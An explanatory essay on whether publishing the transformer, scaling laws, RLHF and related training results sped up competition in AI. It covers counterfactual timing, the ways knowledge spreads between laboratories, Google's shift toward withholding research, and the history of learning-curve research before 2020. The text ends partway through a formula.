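# Whether publishing scaling laws and other training insights accelerated the AI race

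## What was published and what it means to speed up a race

Today's large language models draw on five results published between 2017 and 2022 by researchers at Google, DeepMind (a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company) and OpenAI (the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT). Anyone could read the papers for free, as was customary in machine learning, and rivals did. Some critics hold that competitors learned what works from the papers, which brought dangerous systems closer. Others answer that the results were coming anyway, or that the world was better off for having them early. The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because "speeding up the AI race" can mean several different things.

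### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. It consists mostly of a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a parameter, or weight. The parameters start out random. Developers run the network over a very large body of text, split into tokens that are each a word or a piece of a word. At every point in the text, the network gives a probability to each token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network would give the actual next token a higher probability.

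Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are, so lower is better. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that token, one that gave it 1 in 20 scores 3.0, and one that gave it a probability of 1 scores zero. Loss is a narrow measure of what a model can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that loss has tended to fall smoothly as models grow, while particular skills, such as unscrambling words, sometimes improve suddenly (a pattern that other researchers dispute).

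Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A small model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer with ten times as much compute can use it for more parameters, more tokens or both, and the best mixture is not obvious.

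The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns by making predictions for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model for use, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. A reader can learn a method from a published paper for free but still needs the chips to use it, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

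### The five publications

- June 2017: Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, a network design that relates all the words of a passage to one another at once, where the leading earlier designs worked through them in order.
- June 2017: researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on people's choices between pairs of behaviours, the method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI applied to a general instruction-following language model in a paper of March 2022.
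- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted formulas, which they called scaling laws, that predict a model's loss from its parameters, its data and its compute.
- January 2022: Google researchers showed that large models solve more multi-step problems when a prompt gets them to write out intermediate steps first, and named the practice chain-of-thought prompting.
- March 2022: DeepMind researchers revised the scaling laws and concluded that, for a fixed compute budget, developers should train smaller models on more text, which they called compute-optimal training.

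### Three effects under one name

People who say that a paper accelerated the race may mean that a capability arrived earlier than it otherwise would have, that followers drew closer to the leader, or that money and new companies came in. Only the first is acceleration in the strict sense. An invented case shows how one of these effects can occur without the others. Two laboratories, North and South, are each trying to build a model that can pass a certain engineering exam.

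| What happens | North succeeds | South succeeds | Gap | Laboratories in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | Month 36 | Month 60 | 24 months | 2 |
| North publishes a method that it already uses | Month 36 | Month 42 | 6 months | 2 |
| South publishes a method that it already uses and North lacks | Month 30 | Month 60 | 30 months | 2 |
| A paper excites investors, who fund five start-ups that build on existing models | Month 36 | Month 60 | 24 months | 7 |

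When North publishes, South catches up by 18 months, but the world's first exam-passing model arrives no sooner. When South publishes, that model arrives six months earlier and South falls further behind. The start-ups change neither date. Over a longer period, these effects would influence one another, since new money buys chips and new companies make discoveries. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, describes how the leader can advance faster by using what others share, and how changes in its lead and in the number of contenders then affect the pace.

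A narrower gap between competitors does not necessarily make a race faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model in which three laboratories compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. If every laboratory published every capability finding immediately, they would voluntarily slow to that second pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. The figures come from an assumed scenario, and Gan notes that real releases arrive late, leave much private and also reach foreign rivals. Five papers over five years, from companies that kept other work private, fall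 far short of the full and immediate publication in the model.

A debate about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI trained with RLHF and released in November 2022, produced separate guesses about its effects on AI investment and on timing. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 forum post by Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, guessed that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano was ready to accept that figure as 2 to 5 per cent of all AI investment in a year. But he estimated that skipping the release would have delayed general human-level AI by only one to four weeks, and he suspected that new entrants mattered more than timing. The two guesses are compatible, because a release can attract a lot of investment without bringing human-level AI much closer.

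### What would have happened otherwise

Each of these effects is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the result not come out when it did. Google would still have had the transformer if it had kept it to itself, so publishing a paper first affects everyone else. Some of them may already know the result. According to *Is the scaling race finally on*, a forum post from the week after DeepMind's compute-optimal paper, the paper's results mirrored choices that OpenAI had been making for about a year. To the extent that OpenAI already knew the results, the paper cannot have sped it up. Other groups might have found them independently a little later.

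A laboratory can also withhold research to different degrees. It can delay a paper, leave out the working details, or sell a product without disclosing the method. Each choice gives a different counterfactual, so an argument that one kind of disclosure caused harm may not apply to another.

Publication dates can also mislead about replication lag, the time one group takes to match another's known result. OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. DeepMind announced a stronger model, Gopher, 19 months later, in December 2021. Anderljung and colleagues noted that Gopher's documentation suggests DeepMind had the model by December 2020, which would make the lag seven months.

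### How knowledge travels

A published paper, which describes methods and settings, is one of at least five ways a rival can learn how to build a model. In all of Cottier's cases, the developers had published the model's design and its hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training begins. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, copied GPT-3's settings instead of searching for its own, which Cottier estimates saved it a month. He also estimates that full disclosure of the settings saves anyone trying to replicate such a model about 8 per cent of the total compute.

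A product or public demonstration shows rivals that something works, and therefore what to aim for, even when its maker withholds the method. This existence proof may have mattered more than any list of settings. Rethink Priorities found that Google's laboratories and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers for a model like GPT-3, and seem to have lacked only the insight that such a model would be so useful and the gains from size so predictable. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that helped later developers, ahead of sponsored computing and open-source software. GPT-3 was released both as a paper and as a paid service for programmers, so the publicity cannot be attributed to the paper alone.

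Employees who change companies take their knowledge with them. Non-disclosure agreements may protect a specific secret, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that they do not stop methods and general know-how from spreading this way. Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, is the clearest example. According to the company, as quoted in the forum post *Just Pivot to AI*, several members of its founding team had developed the scaling laws and then led the effort to train GPT-3. They would have known all of this even if none of it had been published.

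Released weights let the recipient skip pre-training. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Distillation, the remaining route, means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In March 2023 Stanford researchers trained LLaMA further on answers from an OpenAI model to make Alpaca, an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues give both cases as examples of how quickly capabilities spread.

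The balance among the routes has shifted. OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights closed from GPT-3 onwards, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts, but since 2023 the number of open-weight models has grown faster than the number of closed ones. Conclusions about a paper published in 2017 therefore may not apply to one published in 2022.

Any claim about papers has to separate these routes, because closing one leaves the others open. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out the arithmetic for withheld models, and it carries over to papers. Suppose that the routes are independent and that each has a constant chance of delivering the knowledge in any given month. Then their rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total:

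average wait = 1 / (rate of papers + rate of all other routes)

If papers would deliver a method at a rate of once a year, and the other routes together at the same rate, the average wait is six months with the paper and twelve without it, so withholding the paper adds six months. If the other routes are three times as fast, the average wait is three months with the paper and four without it, so withholding it adds one month. In practice the routes reinforce each other. Alpaca needed LLaMA's weights as well as OpenAI's outputs, and a new recruit's know-how is more useful to a team that has read the papers. A paper that helps the other routes therefore shortens the wait by more than this calculation shows. Even so, anyone who attributes a rival's success to a paper has to show that the rival did not get the same knowledge from a product, a recruit or a download, and would not soon have done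 so.

### Four answers

Four answers recur in the debate, and the people who give them often have different effects in mind.

One view is that publication mattered greatly. *Just Pivot to AI* argues that when few people believed larger models would keep growing more capable, it was reckless and unethical to do anything that might convince more people.

One argument is that other groups would soon have found the same results anyway, since many were already building larger models on the same open research. Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities estimated that without the papers, another group would have matched GPT-3's capabilities or discovered the scaling laws in about six months (with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months), though he also considers delay a worthwhile goal.

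Others agree that the acceleration happened but think it was worthwhile. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have slowed progress at first but built up an overhang, unused capability that people quickly start using once they notice it, making later change more abrupt.

The last answer attributes most of the acceleration to products and money. *Just Pivot to AI* warns about spreading the idea, but concedes that the evidence for scaling was already public and that it took ChatGPT to convince Meta's AI researchers.

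## Google's publication of the transformer

GPT-3, Gopher, LLaMA and ChatGPT are all transformers. Google's researchers published the design, with working code, in June 2017. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which caught Google unprepared five years later. Google's own leaders have given different accounts of how the company lost its lead, although publishing the design looks like the obvious cause.

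### How the transformer works

In 2017 the best-known translation programs used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. In early versions, one network, the encoder, read the source sentence and updated a list of numbers after each word. A second, the decoder, wrote the translation from the final list. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) describes a weakness of this design, which is that the final list had to hold everything about the sentence, however long it was. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this weakness with a technique called attention. It let the decoder use the encoder's lists for all the words, giving more weight to those that mattered for the next word of the translation.

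Vaswani and colleagues kept attention and dropped the recurrent networks. In a transformer, the words of a sentence draw on one another directly. For each word, the network does the following:

1. It turns the word into a list of numbers and adds further numbers that encode the word's position, since nothing else in the design records word order.
2. From that list it calculates three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value, using parameters that it learns in training.
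3. It multiplies the word's query by the key of every word in the sentence, number by number, and adds up the products. The total is a score for how relevant each of those words is.
4. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, because very large scores would slow down learning.
5. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, using a function called softmax.
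6. It adds up the values of all the words in proportion to their weights. The result is the word's new representation.

For all the words at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V and with d standing for the key's length, this becomes:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In a simplified example, the model computes a new representation of "it" in "The dog barked because it was hungry" using only three of the other words. If "dog" scores 3 after the division, "hungry" 1 and "barked" 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The new representation of "it" then consists mostly of the value for "dog". When Vaswani and colleagues inspected a trained model, they found parts that seemed to link the word "its" to what it referred to in much the same way. Their standard model ran eight such calculations in parallel in each layer, and had six layers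 in the encoder and six in the decoder.

A recurrent network cannot process the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time. A transformer layer can process all the words at the same time. This is true of the decoder too during training, because the correct translation is already known and the program only has to prevent the calculation for each word from using later words. A finished model still writes one token at a time. Attention also takes less calculation when sentences are short. For a sentence of 50 tokens, with 512 numbers representing each, an attention layer needs roughly a tenth of the operations of a recurrent one. The advantage disappears once the number of tokens exceeds the number of values representing each token, which is 512 in this example.

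Vaswani and colleagues tested the design by having it translate a standard set of English sentences into German. The BLEU score measures, out of 100, how closely a program's output matches human translations. An ensemble is a group of models that produce an answer together.

| System | BLEU score, English to German | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier recurrent system, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
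| Facebook's convolutional system, single model | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Facebook's convolutional system, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, standard size | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The standard transformer beat Facebook's ensemble with about one twenty-third of the compute. On French, the large model scored 41.0 in the conference version of the paper and 41.8 in a later version. Either score was a record for a single model, but two older ensembles had scored slightly above 41.0.

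The cost of training may have been the most useful figure for a rival. The large model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, which many university departments could have afforded. The paper listed the settings, and readers could download the code. Larger versions of the model did better than smaller ones. Another result suggested that the design was good for more than translation, as a transformer with little tuning came close to the best programs at working out the grammar of English sentences.

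### Why Google published it

Google published the transformer largely because it published most of its AI research. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, technology companies had spent a decade attracting academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. A company that broke the promise risked losing those researchers. In May 2023, the Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* described Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research for years, as running his department like a university. The department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019.

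Google also had little apparent reason to keep the transformer secret. The team wanted to improve translation, and nobody had yet shown that the same design could be used for conversation or programming. In the early 2025 podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shazeer, one of the paper's eight authors, whether Google should have kept the transformer to itself. Shazeer answered that Google had probably needed to see how large the opportunity was, and that what other companies were doing often made this clear. He added that AI was nothing like a fixed pie and that he was glad the transformer had spread.

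### What OpenAI and Google built with it

OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, a year after Google's paper. Its researchers took the decoder half of Google's design, trained it to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, and then adjusted it for particular language tests. When they replaced the transformer with a recurrent network, the average score fell by 5.6 points. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1. Meta, Anthropic and EleutherAI later built their language models on the same design.

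In October 2018, Google researchers released BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in missing words, and a year later the company was using it to interpret search queries. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, credits BERT and a later model called MUM with some of the largest improvements in search quality of those years. Because these models improved an existing product, people outside the company had little reason to notice them.

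Google also had chatbots. Dean told Patel that many employees, at home during the pandemic, enjoyed chatting over lunch with Meena, an internal system that existed well before ChatGPT. Its successor, LaMDA, was convincing enough that one engineer thought it was sentient. In 2022 Google let the public try a restricted version of LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. It released a general chatbot, Bard, only in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT had become immediately popular.

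### Whether the paper cost Google its lead

The best-known statement that publication helped OpenAI comes from Dean. According to the Post, he told a staff meeting in February 2023 that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its scientific papers. The newspaper paraphrased Dean, citing two anonymous people with knowledge of the meeting. He was also announcing limits on publication, which gave him a reason to stress how the papers had helped competitors. Still, his remark fits what OpenAI built, since GPT-1 and every model that followed it were built around Google's design.

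Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the company's own choices. In a December 2025 conversation at Stanford University, published as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said of the period when the transformer paper came out, "We actually didn't take it all that seriously." He added that Google had not necessarily invested in scaling up compute and had been too scared to offer people chatbots because they "say dumb things". He congratulated OpenAI on having the insight to go ahead, and noted that it had done so partly with people from Google, such as Ilya Sutskever, who left in 2015 to help found OpenAI.

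Pichai gave a kinder account in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Collison had asked about the familiar story that Google invented the transformer and others turned it into products, not about Brin's remarks. Pichai called the story "a bit misunderstood", since Google had used transformers in Search straight away and had conceived of a product like ChatGPT with LaMDA. But he said the version of LaMDA he saw was too toxic to release and had not been through full RLHF training, and that a company known for search had a higher bar for quality. He also thought OpenAI had received a signal that Google missed, because its work with GitHub, a website where programmers share code, let it see how much better each new model was at programming.

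Pichai's answer deals with only half of Brin's complaint, because it shows that Google used the transformer but not that Google spent enough on making transformers bigger. The two men largely agree about the facts of the delay in releasing a chatbot, and Dean gave Patel a similar account. He said that the early chatbots made too many mistakes when judged as search engines, and that Google did not quite appreciate how useful they could be for other tasks, such as drafting a letter or summarising a text. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had left to start a competitor, told the Post that Google had held back to protect its existing revenue, not out of caution.

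All four men had reputations or businesses to protect, but none of them disputes that Google had the design, its own AI chips, enormous data centres and a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out. The paper let OpenAI compete, but it doesn't fully explain why a company with those advantages lost first place. Google also hesitated, which let OpenAI reach the public first. The loss was temporary, and Pichai thinks outsiders saw that Google had caught up when it released Gemini 2.5 in 2025.

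Brin's admission makes the paper look less responsible for Google's lost lead, since Google's own hesitation also contributed, but more likely to have made capable AI arrive sooner. If Google had kept the transformer secret and still declined to scale it up or release a chatbot, Google would have used the design for years to improve search results and translations, and for little else. Publishing the paper gave the design to a company that was willing to scale it up and release a chatbot.

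Pichai guessed that in an alternative history Google probably shipped a product like ChatGPT about nine months later, which would limit this effect. But in that history, OpenAI had already shown what GPT-3 could do. If Shazeer is right that Google learned the size of the opportunity from other companies, Google would have had less reason to hurry without rivals building transformers.

### Whether someone else would have found it

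By 2017 much of the transformer was already public. Besides the attention technique of 2014, there were several close relatives, which Vaswani and colleagues cite:

- In 2015 Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues built networks that applied attention repeatedly to a stored text and did not have to go through it word by word.
- In 2016 Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata applied attention among the words of a single text, though still inside a recurrent network.
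- In the same year Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google, among them Jakob Uszkoreit, compared pairs of sentences using attention without a recurrent network. Uszkoreit later proposed the replacement of recurrent networks that became the transformer.
- In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers published the convolutional translation system in the table above. It combined attention with another kind of network that can process all the words of a sentence at once.

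Facebook's system matters most here because it shows that a well-funded competitor was working on the same bottleneck at the same time but had picked a worse solution. Shazeer told Patel that the idea was in some sense "in the air", but that some group still had to do it. Dean preferred to call such ideas partially in the air, with one missing piece that somebody has to supply.

We can only guess how long another group would have taken to develop the transformer if Google had not published it. According to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of the field, researchers after 2015 mostly modified existing attention techniques or applied them to new tasks. The necessary parts were therefore public for about two years before anyone built a translation system from attention alone. But the payoff was large, testing the idea took only eight chips and half a week, and several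 groups were looking for faster designs, so another few years of failure seems unlikely. Even a short delay could have mattered, though, because GPT-1 came out only 12 months after the paper.

OpenAI might also have gone ahead with a worse design. It was already training recurrent networks to predict text in early 2017, and the recurrent version of GPT-1 it tested worked, though less well than the transformer. But the models after GPT-1 depended on being spread over thousands of chips, which is much harder for a network that processes words in sequence.

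### Google closes up

In February 2023, Dean announced that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products, which reversed the old custom. People working on language models had felt the change earlier, because Google's executives declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT in December 2022. One former researcher told the Post that getting a paper approved could take repeated, intense reviews with senior staff. Many employees welcomed the new rule, and one at the meeting complained that "OpenAI was beating us at our own game". Others worried that competitors would publish the same findings first, or that managers would use the reviews to bury awkward research, such as a 2020 paper on the harms of large language models by members of Google's ethics team.

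Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google had laid off that January, wrote in a blog post that a company gains from publishing in peacetime because the whole field grows. In "wartime mode", he wrote, how fast competitors' shares are growing also matters.

OpenAI, which had gained much from Google's openness, had drawn a similar conclusion and no longer shared its own research as freely. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* recounts that Sutskever told The Verge the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. His stated reason was danger, since giving AI away made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful.

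By early 2025 Google decided case by case whether to publish its research. Dean told Patel that it still published many papers openly, held some back until the product was out, described others without every detail, and might not publish the most critical work at all. That April the Financial Times reported stricter rules at Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Dean's research group. The laboratory now delayed some papers by six months and required several approvals to publish, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report. Márquez and Mora, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, add that the delays applied to papers on generative AI that the laboratory considered strategic. One researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper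 now.

DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Some of its researchers described motives that had little to do with protecting inventions. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that DeepMind had also held up work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, objected to the harm to science. She told The Next Web, for *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), that it was hard to imagine DeepMind now releasing something like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, so readily.

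A six-month embargo would have done little to keep the transformer from OpenAI. The paper would have come out in December 2017 instead of June, and GPT-1 might have slipped from mid-2018 to the end of that year. Dean's 2023 rule could have caused a longer delay, depending on how quickly Google built the design into a product. Outsiders can tell little about the network behind a translation service or search engine, so they would have had to learn the design from the paper or from somebody who had worked on it.

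### The authors leave

All eight people who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" had left Google by the end of 2023. Illia Polosukhin had already gone when the paper appeared. Aidan Gomez, who had worked on it as a 20-year-old intern, later co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. In 2021, Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, and Ashish Vaswani left and then started two AI companies, one after the other. Noam Shazeer left, frustrated with Google's reluctance to release a chatbot, and founded Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters.

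Had Google kept the transformer secret, these departures would still have spread it, but more slowly. Kaiser joined OpenAI three years after it released GPT-1 in 2018. Neither Polosukhin nor Gomez went there, and a former employee who passed on an unpublished design would have risked a lawsuit. The paper almost certainly brought the transformer to OpenAI sooner than departing employees would have.

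Google paid more than $2 billion in 2024 to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, and made him one of the leaders of its Gemini models. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic, and at about the same time Nvidia hired Vaswani and his team. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that such researchers bring knowledge that papers and code don't contain, such as which ideas are worth pursuing and how to run enormous experiments, and that they attract other scientists. By August 2026 Fortune was calling Dean Google's former chief scientist.

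Shazeer's move cannot explain how OpenAI got the transformer, which OpenAI had already been using for eight years. The move is more relevant to Google's newer restrictions, because an embargo can delay a paper for six months, but Shazeer had spent the previous two years helping to lead the work that Google was no longer publishing. The restrictions may also have led some researchers to leave. Many scientists had joined Google on the understanding that they could publish, and the Post reported that a group of them left after Dean's rule because they no longer could.

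## Learning-curve research before 2020

The scaling laws OpenAI published in January 2020 let developers estimate how well a large language model would perform before paying to train it. Researchers had been making narrower predictions of this kind since at least 1993, and a team at the Chinese search company Baidu published much of the pattern in 2017. If other groups were about to work out the rest, OpenAI's paper cannot have sped up the discovery by much.

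The earlier work mostly concerned learning curves, which show how a program's error falls as its training data grows. Many of these curves follow a power law:

error = a / mᵇ

Here m is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Each tenfold increase in data divides the error by the same number, which depends on the exponent b. A hundred times as much data cuts the error by 90 per cent if b is 0.5, but by only 37 per cent if b is 0.1. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a power law appears as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. Researchers can therefore fit the line to cheap experiments and extend it to predict the results of expensive ones.

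### From handwritten digits to photographs

In 1993 researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had a new network for reading handwritten digits, but training it on all 60,000 of their examples would take three weeks. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, worked out a way to tell beforehand whether it was worth the time:

1. Train the network on several smaller sets of digits, and measure its error both on those digits and on new ones.
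2. Assume that the two errors approach the same floor as the data grows, one from below and the other from above, and that each does so by a power law.
3. Add the two errors together, which gives about twice the floor. Then subtract one from the other, which leaves only the power law.
4. Extend both lines to the full 60,000 digits.

After training on 12,000 digits, the team predicted that the new network would have less than half the error of the old one when trained on all the data. They then ran the full training, and the result was close to the prediction. Like later users of scaling laws, they wanted to use small training runs to decide which large ones to do. But they varied only the amount of data and kept each network the same size.

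Eight years later, Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill (2001) complained in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* that most people in their field still compared language programs on a million words or fewer, although hundreds of billions were available online. They tested several methods on far more text, drawn from a collection of a billion words. The task was to choose the right word from an easily confused set, such as "to", "two" and "too". Nobody had to label the examples by hand, because well-edited text already contains the right answer. Language models that predict the next word have the same advantage.

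In July 2017, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University trained image classifiers on 300 million photographs, when the standard dataset had about a million. They concluded that accuracy rose logarithmically with the amount of data, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of percentage points.

### What Baidu measured

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu argued in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017) that results of this kind followed a single pattern. They thought the error rates Banko and Brill reported appeared to follow a power law, as did those of Baidu's own speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2. They found it curious that Sun's team had settled on a logarithmic relationship instead. The two are hard to tell apart over a limited range, but if accuracy gained the same number of points with each doubling of the data,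 it would eventually pass 100 per cent, whereas an error that shrinks by a fixed fraction each time never reaches zero.

To test the pattern, the Baidu team took leading published models in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions, the smallest typically around a thousandth of the whole and each later one about twice the size of the one before. For each portion they searched for the network size that made the fewest errors on fresh examples. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips, spread over many chips, and the longest single run lasted six weeks.

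All four areas produced power laws. The exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theorists had usually predicted 0.5 or 1, so the models needed far more data to improve than theory suggested. The last column below shows what each exponent implies. Comparisons between rows are rough because the error measures differ.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
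|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Images given the wrong label | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 36,000 times as much |

Changing the network's design hardly affected the exponent. Two different recurrent networks improved at predicting words at almost exactly the same rate. A different training algorithm lowered the loss of the character models by about 5 per cent, but left the curve about as steep as before. The best network size grew predictably, though more slowly than the data. For most of the word models, the best network had about five times as many parameters when there was ten times as much text.

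The researchers expected the line to hold only over a middle range of data sizes. Models with very little data could only guess, and with enough data, error would reach a floor, caused partly by mislabelled examples and partly by real ambiguity in the data. None of their models for real tasks had reached this floor.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu recommended using the curves for planning. A team could compare designs on small datasets and then scale up the best one. If a larger model strayed from the curve, something was probably wrong with its settings, and the researchers had caught problems in their own language models this way. A company could project how much data and compute it needed for a given accuracy, then decide whether to collect more data or buy more machines. Chip designers could estimate how much accuracy a faster chip would bring. The researchers wrote that the search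 for better network designs often depended on "unreliable epiphany", and they presented scaling as the lower-risk way to make progress.

### Amodei's account and the argument over priority

Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, traces his belief in scaling to Baidu. He joined its Silicon Valley laboratory in late 2014 to work on speech recognition under Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor. According to 虎嗅网's *百度最狠前员工* (2026), a Chinese profile of Amodei, the laboratory hired him because Gregory Diamos had come across code Amodei had written at Stanford. Diamos later co-wrote the 2017 study.

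In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Dario Amodei described network size and the amount of data as independent dials. He said the speech models he trained got better as he increased them and trained for longer. He "didn't measure things precisely in those days", and at first he thought the effect might be peculiar to speech.

Amodei explained to Patel in 2023 what changed his mind. Shortly before OpenAI started, he met Ilya Sutskever, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that the effect was general, and over the next two years he saw it again in robotics and in programs that played the video game Dota. GPT-1 then convinced him that language was the place to apply it, because a model that had learned to predict text needed only a little more training to do other tasks.

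Records from the time partly support these memories, though hindsight can improve such accounts. Amodei was the first author of the Deep Speech 2 paper. Hestness and colleagues read its results as showing that error rates fell by a power law as the data grew. Ng told Fortune (2015) that much of the progress in machine learning came from more computing power and data, which he called "an unpopular opinion in academia". These records show that the laboratory knew about the trend in speech, but it is less clear whether anybody there expected it to hold for language too.

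The 2024 interview revived an argument over whether Baidu had discovered scaling laws before OpenAI, as Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* describes. Amodei said in the interview that OpenAI's 2020 paper was the first to show the pattern for language. That overlooks the results for word and character models that Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had published two years earlier, which OpenAI's paper cited. Baidu has the stronger claim to showing that a power law in data holds across several fields, and OpenAI has the stronger claim to the formula for compute. Bell Labs was already using the power law in 1993.

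How the idea reached OpenAI matters more here than who deserves credit for it. Amodei had already moved there when Baidu's paper came out, so withholding the paper would not have kept the idea from OpenAI.

### Why the study drew little investment

The 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues had discouraging results for language. Halving the loss of a word model would have taken 36,000 times as much text. Hestness and colleagues saw immense potential in making the curve steeper, but nobody knew how to do that. The exponents that Kaplan and colleagues fitted at OpenAI in 2020 were about as small, so a more encouraging curve does not explain why OpenAI went ahead with scaling.

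By then, however, OpenAI had built GPT-1 and GPT-2 and could see what abilities came with a modest fall in loss. The Baidu curves predicted only error rates, so they gave no indication of what abilities might come with lower ones. An investor in 2017 could therefore have accepted all of the study's results without having any reason to think that a better word predictor would be worth much money.

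Researchers also had little incentive to pursue the idea. Baidu had given Amodei plenty of data and chips and asked for the best possible speech recogniser, but he told Patel that a young academic has to make a mark by inventing something clever and new. He thought most people were focused on the problem in front of them. In robotics, for example, where data was scarce, researchers could easily conclude that scaling did not work.

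Baidu's own inaction is harder to explain. The work had lost its most senior supporter when Ng left in March 2017, nine months before the study appeared. Scale had not always produced the best results inside the company either. *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (成, 2026) recounts an internal speech recognition test in which a team of search engineers in Beijing narrowly beat the Silicon Valley laboratory. Ng took over the Beijing team anyway. The test may have made managers less willing to back larger networks, but it took place about three years before the study, so this is only a guess.

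OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had a similar reception at first. The essayist Gwern (2020) observed that the company released it "to remarkably little interest from researchers". Learning curves from much smaller networks had little chance of persuading the field when even a working model did not do so immediately.

### What was still missing in 2019

The last major step before OpenAI's paper came in September 2019. Jonathan Rosenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues varied the size of the network and the amount of data together, on both images and text. Apart from a correction for models that do little better than guess, their formula was:

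error = a / Dᵅ + b / Nᵝ + c

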